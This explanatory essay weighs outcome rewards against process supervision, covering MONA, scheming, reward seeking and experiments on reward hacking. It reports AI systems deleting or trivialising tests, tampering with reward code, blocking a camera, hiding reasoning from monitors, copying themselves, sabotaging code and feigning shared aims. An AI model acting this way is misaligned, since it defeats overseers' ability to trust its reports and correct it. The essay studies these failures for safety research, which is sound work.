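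An observer who didn't know about the food would probably say that the agent was playing, or opening boxes for its own sake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no clear-cut feature separates such intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones like food. They instead place rewards on a continuum, according to how directly each is connected to evolutionary success.

Koch and colleagues cite this work in support of the idea that agents learn dense proxies for sparse rewards, but it supports the idea only indirectly. In these experiments, a search outside the agent chose the reward for opening boxes, and the agent then learned from it. The agent in the key maze, by contrast, never received a reward for keys. The optimal reward argument explains why a designer, or evolution, might build in a reward for a means. It does not address whether a learner rewarded only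 for the end will come to treat the means as an end.

### The analogy with evolution

The most popular argument by analogy, which compares training to evolution, has the same difficulty. Koch and colleagues describe evolution as approximately maximising reproductive success. Yet people generally don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, friendship and love, which used to go along with reproductive success. A taste for high-calorie food helped our ancestors survive, but it often leads to obesity where such food is plentiful. The key maze shows the same pattern, with keys in place of calories.

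The analogy does show that a selection process with a simple criterion can produce creatures with many other aims, and that pursuing those aims can stop satisfying the criterion when the environment changes. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that evolution works very differently from neural network training, and the critics think this difference undermines the comparison.

Quintin Pope made the most detailed case against comparing reinforcement learning to evolution in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution selects genes, which build a brain with certain rewards and a way of learning from them. The person then learns most of what they know and want during their own life, and evolution doesn't adjust what they have learned. Reinforcement learning, however, adjusts the trained network directly, many times over. A closer analogy for a trained agent would therefore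 be a person learning from their experiences, with the brain's built-in rewards corresponding to the reward function.

Seen this way, someone who eats too much sugar is responding to a reward that evolution built in, and the mistake of rewarding a means lies in the design of that reward. Pope also points out that modern people who love ice cream grew up with it and learned to like it, rather than growing up in the ancestral environment and then moving to ours. The keys agent, in contrast, learned in one kind of maze and then acted in another.

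This objection weakens the analogy as evidence about agents trained on outcomes, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which don't depend on evolution. The analogy also still applies to developers who choose reward functions by trial and error, keeping whatever gives the best results. Like evolution, they may end up rewarding things that merely tended to go with success.

### Subgoals inside trained networks

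The experiments above infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers have also looked inside networks for subgoals that no reward mentioned.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues searched for human chess concepts in a program that had learned only from wins, draws and losses. They recovered many, including the balance of material between the two sides, using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a concept from the network's internal activity. They also approximated the network's predictions of the result with a weighted count of the pieces. During training, the weights settled close to the textbook values, which count a rook as five pawns and a queen as nine.

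AlphaZero had therefore learned roughly the values that a designer would have assigned as rewards for captures. This doesn't show that it pursues captures for their own sake, and it readily gives up pieces when its search finds that doing so leads to a win. The piece values are useful estimates that the rest of the position can outweigh.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. They could use probes to read from the network, several moves ahead, which squares the agent was going to cross and which way it was going to push the boxes. When they altered the network's internal activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to take that route, so the network was using these plans to choose its moves.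 The usual Sokoban reward includes a bonus for each box on a target, so this agent had some intermediate rewards, but none for planning or for following a particular route.

An agent can represent a subgoal without valuing it for its own sake. A traveller who plans to change trains in Cologne will head there with determination, but will take a direct train if one becomes available, unless they also want to visit Cologne. A probe that detects Cologne in the plan can't be used to determine whether the traveller values going there for its own sake. That requires changing the situation so that the intermediate step no longer helps the agent reach its goal, then observing whether the agent still pursues it.

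A learner that is still training would eventually adjust, as the one in Sutton and Barto's conditioning simulation did. But developers usually stop updating a network before they test or deploy it. The agent can then go on collecting keys indefinitely, because new experience no longer changes the estimate that made keys attractive. This holds whether or not the attraction ever involved anything more than that estimate.

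Separating features that occurred together in training can also give a more complicated result than expected. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level, and then the end of the level from the wall. The critic's value estimates tracked the wall, but the agent ran past it.

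## Does rewarding only outcomes encourage score-seeking and long-range plans?

An outcome reward reinforces whatever an agent did on the way to a good result, including steps nobody understood or wanted. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. In one attempt it runs twelve commands, and the seventh deletes a test the agent couldn't satisfy. The remaining tests pass, so the attempt earns the reward. If other attempts at the same task fail, GRPO gives all twelve commands the same positive advantage, and the deletion becomes more likely along with the rest.

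Better credit assignment wouldn't help here. Averaging over many attempts removes credit from steps that don't affect the outcome, but attempts that include the deletion succeed more often. An accurate method therefore gives the deletion more credit than the legitimate commands around it.

On long tasks, an outcome reward also favours agents that check their progress and persist after setbacks, although the reward doesn't specify either habit. If each of 64 turns carries a 1 per cent risk of a mistake that ruins the task unless repaired, an agent that repairs none finishes 53 per cent of the time, while one that notices and repairs half finishes 73 per cent of the time. Some subgoals are useful for almost any long task, such as getting more information, gaining access to more files or avoiding interruption. Many writers on AI safety worry that training on long tasks will teach agents to pursue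 these things in general, much as the agent in the maze went on collecting keys. Training can only teach this where such subgoals increase the reward, so an agent whose training environment offers no extra access isn't rewarded for seeking it.

### The case for supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. In it, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue that developers should judge a system by how it works and rely as little as possible on its results. One of their examples is a program that advises a business. An outcome-based version learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based version learns to propose actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly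 with the help of AI tools.

People already trust some things for this second kind of reason. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed or fail.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over thirty years, don't produce outcomes in time for training. Second, when the outcome can be measured, a sufficiently capable system will find unwanted ways to raise the measurement, such as interfering with the sensors.

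The proposal depends on dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could define the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the unsuitable ones and combine the rest. A person can judge each of these steps without knowing the final answer. It is much less clear how to divide up a task such as inventing a new theory.

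Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that end-to-end training nearly always gives better results on any single measure. Vision and language researchers started with structured systems and abandoned them for this reason. Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based training an attractor, meaning that developers who adopt it find it hard to go back. In 2022 they thought process-based systems were still ahead, because most software used little machine learning. Since then, developers of reasoning models and agents have mostly chosen outcome rewards, as one would expect if end-to-end training gives better results.

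### Long tasks and long-term goals

An agent can work on a long task without having a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith (*Scheming AIs*, 2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period that training directly pushes a model to care about. Suppose an agent's tasks last one working day and its only reward comes in the evening. Training can reinforce tidying its files at noon, because that may help it finish on time, but collecting passwords that will be useful next month doesn't raise that day's reward.

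The length of this period depends on how far ahead training looks for rewards to credit to an action, not on when the rewards arrive. If the agent received a reward every hour, and training still gave its morning actions credit for the afternoon's rewards, the incentivized episode would still last a day. If a program gave today's actions credit for tomorrow's reward, the period would be two days, whatever the designer called an episode.

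Carlsmith describes two ways in which a model could nevertheless acquire a goal that outlasts the episode. The first is ordinary generalisation. An agent trained to increase a company's profit by the evening may have learned to increase profit in general, because nothing in training distinguished the two goals. In the second, the long-term goal gives the agent a reason to perform well in training. If the agent understands that training changes it, and that good results will lead developers to deploy it as it is, then scoring well now serves its later plans. Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for an agent that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

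He also distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to instil a long-term goal. Longer episodes teach an agent to plan further ahead, which may make a goal without a time limit more likely, but training still puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about what happens after the episode ends. For short episodes, suppose a company wants an agent to build up its business over ten years but can only score the agent's weekly plans. The agent may learn to write plans that score well, or it may adopt the ten-year aim. In the second case, the training has worked and the agent's goal extends far beyond any episode. If that goal is slightly wrong, the agent has a long-term reason to prevent anyone from correcting it.

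Supervising single steps doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn short-range goals. If the supervisor rewards each step for its contribution to a distant aim, the agent may learn to pursue that aim.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the way reinforcement learning algorithms work does not imply that they produce agents that want reward, although people often describe them that way. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

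The REINFORCE update shows why it takes an argument to conclude that an agent trained on reward will seek reward. After the agent has acted, the update multiplies the change in the weights by the return. The network need not observe the return, which only strengthens whatever produced the actions. The corridor with the key could, for example, also contain a hidden panel, behind which a button sets the reward counter to a million. Pressing the button would earn more than anything else, but training does not push an agent towards it if the agent never opens the panel. If the agent presses it once by accident, the push is enormous. Whether training produces an agent that seeks to raise the counter thus depends on exploration as well as on the reward function.

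In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued the opposite in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Because people make mistakes when they score an agent's work, an agent that does whatever earns the highest score will outperform an honest one wherever the two differ. Training across many tasks should therefore favour the score-seeking agent.

Turner's argument has two weak points when applied to language models. He limits it to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, but a network trained by such a method can learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent did, and could in principle plan to obtain reward. A language model's pretraining text also includes discussion of reward and reinforcement learning. The model may therefore reason about what a scorer rewards early in reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce that reasoning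 if it leads to higher reward.

Reward hacking alone doesn't settle the dispute. A model that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program has exploited a badly specified task, but it may not have the reward number as its goal. Tampering with the reward itself would be better evidence of that goal. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to control the number, at least in that model, although the rare tampering occurred without training on that exploit.

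### Which motives survive training?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives lead an agent to behave in ways that make training preserve those motives. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that only wants to write correct code loses reward on them. Training therefore favours any motive that leads the agent to pass them.

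Several different motives would produce this behaviour. The agent may seek the reward itself, or it may seek to remain in use, which the essay treats as a closely related motive. It may want something far in the future, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek high reward because it has to be deployed to bring that about. Or it may have several narrower drives, such as one for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model, which together produce the same behaviour.

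These agents would be hard to tell apart during training. One proposed check is for developers to credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the agent seeks | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts, even if developers will then retrain it |
| To remain in use | Declines, to avoid being changed |
| A distant aim that requires deployment | Declines, for the same reason |
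| Several narrow aims | Depends on the aims |

The check can therefore expose an agent that seeks reward, but an agent with a long-term goal may pass it. If developers keep adjusting training until a model passes their checks, they may select for agents that are good at passing them.

Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that process supervision does not change the selection pressure in favour of schemers, which are agents that seek approval in order to be deployed. They argue that when selection no longer depends on outcomes, agents that want good outcomes for their own sake lose their advantage, but schemers keep theirs because they will do whatever supervisors reward.

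Selection alone does not determine which motive an agent acquires, because several motives fit the training equally well and others fit it almost as well. The essay lists considerations that might decide between them. Many possible long-term aims would lead to scheming, which might make it common. But reasoning from a distant aim to the need for reward takes time, so training might favour simpler drives. An agent that only seeks reward during training might also lose its original aim, so that reward becomes its final goal. One reader objected that counting possible aims shows little without explaining which ones neural networks tend to learn.

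Mallen and Shlegeris also note that many current models probably finish training without some forms of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because they never explored them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the model also omits how an AI's reflection on its own motives might change them. The original essay is best read as an account of which motives are compatible with high reward, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate how likely each one is.

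### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", a method that keeps later rewards from influencing earlier actions. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) treats MONA as a newer name for the idea that Ought had promoted, which goes back largely to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high return. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later pass it. Flattering a user to get a better rating is single-step hacking, because one response is enough.

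Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns immediately and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, $r^A_t$:

$$\text{Ordinary: } \; r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_t + r^A_t$$

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent attempts the task as usual. The program then divides each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and updates the agent as if every step were a complete episode. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

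This differs from adding step scores to an outcome reward. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) suggested that supervising steps might be more accurate and better aligned, if its results generalised beyond mathematics. But in ordinary reinforcement learning with step scores, every earlier action is still credited with the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent then learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high outcome score, and that this process may include undesirable steps the overseer can't recognise.

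The MONA paper states the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some part of the world if its action can change that part and thereby affect the quantity it is optimising. An ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has it only over the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but not by preparing a later deception.

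The three-state task studied by Marklund and colleagues shows another effect of this short view. When their agent received each state's value as a reward and added these rewards up, it stayed in the intermediate state forever. A MONA agent that received the same values as approval would move from that state to the goal, because moving is worth 19.8 and staying is worth 18.6. It would gain nothing by collecting approval repeatedly, since it never adds up approval over time.

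How well the agent does depends on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return expected under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the return expected when an expert takes over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it picks the action that would give the expert the highest expected return from there, instead of copying the expert's choice. Real overseers can't forecast returns exactly, so these results describe ideal cases.

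### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of Gemini's tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests passed.

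Suppose a model could write ten demanding tests or ten trivial ones, all equally correct, and its programs would pass 70 per cent of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the demanding tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits test-writing with these totals, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits test-writing with 0.1 in both cases.

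After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the difference. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The program was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

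MONA agents scored lower on the tests they wrote but higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither kind of agent saw. The result held across ten training runs per method. Both methods used the same rewards, and both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, so the difference comes from whether the reward for the program influenced how the agents wrote the tests. The experiment doesn't show that terminal-only reward was the cause, because both kinds of agent also received an intermediate reward for their tests.

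Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it otherwise solved the problems too well to improve, and they believed this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. The test score also ignored coverage, so MONA did not reward the agent for writing demanding tests. The model already tended to write reasonable tests, and training left that largely unchanged. If it had started out writing trivial ones, this score would not have corrected the problem.

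In another language-model setting, ordinary reinforcement learning taught agents to hide reasoning from a monitor, while MONA did not.

In a small grid world, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent looked. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could push in two boxes if it first blocked the camera with a box. If the intended solution took 10 steps and the exploit took 25, their returns would be 0.90 and 1.75.

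Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value of each state for an agent that already behaved as intended, then added varying amounts of random error. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead learned to push in one box. Lengthening its horizon made it more likely to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons were safe.

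They also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, which shows that the method does more than steer exploration away from the exploit. However, the approval in this grid was unusually good because it came from a solution the designers had already calculated.

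### When approval depends on outcomes

Approval protects against multi-step reward hacking only if it doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a second model with fixed weights finish the task and used its result as the approval, multi-step reward hacking returned, even though the agent in training couldn't coordinate with its own later steps.

The programming task shows why. If another model writes the program, it too will pass trivial tests more often than demanding ones. Trivial tests therefore get better results and more approval, so the agent learns to write them. This sets up the second model for a high score, and the overseer approves the tests based on that score without checking whether they are any good.

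The same problem affects many of the step scores that developers use to make learning faster. Farquhar and colleagues say their condition rules out Math-Shepherd's method, because its scores come from finished attempts. The same objection applies to progress rewards based on the chance of success and to value functions learned from final results. These methods are useful because they carry information from the outcome back to earlier steps, so they also carry back any error in how the outcome is measured.

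Overseers can base their approval of an agent's actions on forecasts, outcomes or something in between. The safest approach is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. They can instead judge how useful an action seems, assuming that the agent will continue. This is less restrictive because evaluating a plan is often easier than making one. They can also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market. But traders might notice that a trick will earn a high score and bet on it, so the overseers would approve a trick they hadn't understood. At the other extreme, overseers watch the whole attempt in the real environment and calculate approval from the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

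### What the short view costs

An agent that learns only what an overseer can recognise as useful will miss good strategies that the overseer can't. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because nobody would have approved it in advance.

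In Go, learning from the result was worth it because the rules define winning exactly. The case for MONA is stronger when the measure of success is unreliable and the overseer can't tell a brilliant move from an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

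The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write the expected answers into its program on the second turn. If a designer treated a reasoning model's whole answer as one step, MONA would not limit planning within that answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be quite small for a very capable system.

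A compromise is to let the agent look a few steps ahead and use approval to account for later steps. Longer horizons usually improve performance and make hacking more likely, but neither effect is guaranteed. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent pursues a reward two steps away because it does not see the large loss that comes right after it.

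### Evidence from trained language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human preferences, to test whether they would adopt subgoals that nobody had asked for. In one case, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself. The argument about long tasks predicts this kind of behaviour, but the comparison can't identify the cause. Models from different developers also differ in their data, size and abilities, and training on human preferences normally uses reinforcement learning and a score for the finished answer too.

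Experimental evidence is better on what happens after a model learns to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used extra documents or instructions to teach a pretrained model ways to exploit coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks that Anthropic had used in training its own models. The model learned to use the exploits, and its misbehaviour spread to situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

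When the training instructions described exploiting the tasks as acceptable, the model still learned to exploit them but no longer misbehaved more widely. The reward came at the same point and reinforced the same exploits with or without those instructions, so the outcome reward alone doesn't determine the wider behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of agent it is when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. The study links learned cheating to other misconduct, but it doesn't show whether rewarding intermediate steps would have prevented the cheating.

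The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them to imitate examples, with no reward involved. A habit of cheating can therefore spread between tasks even without an outcome reward.
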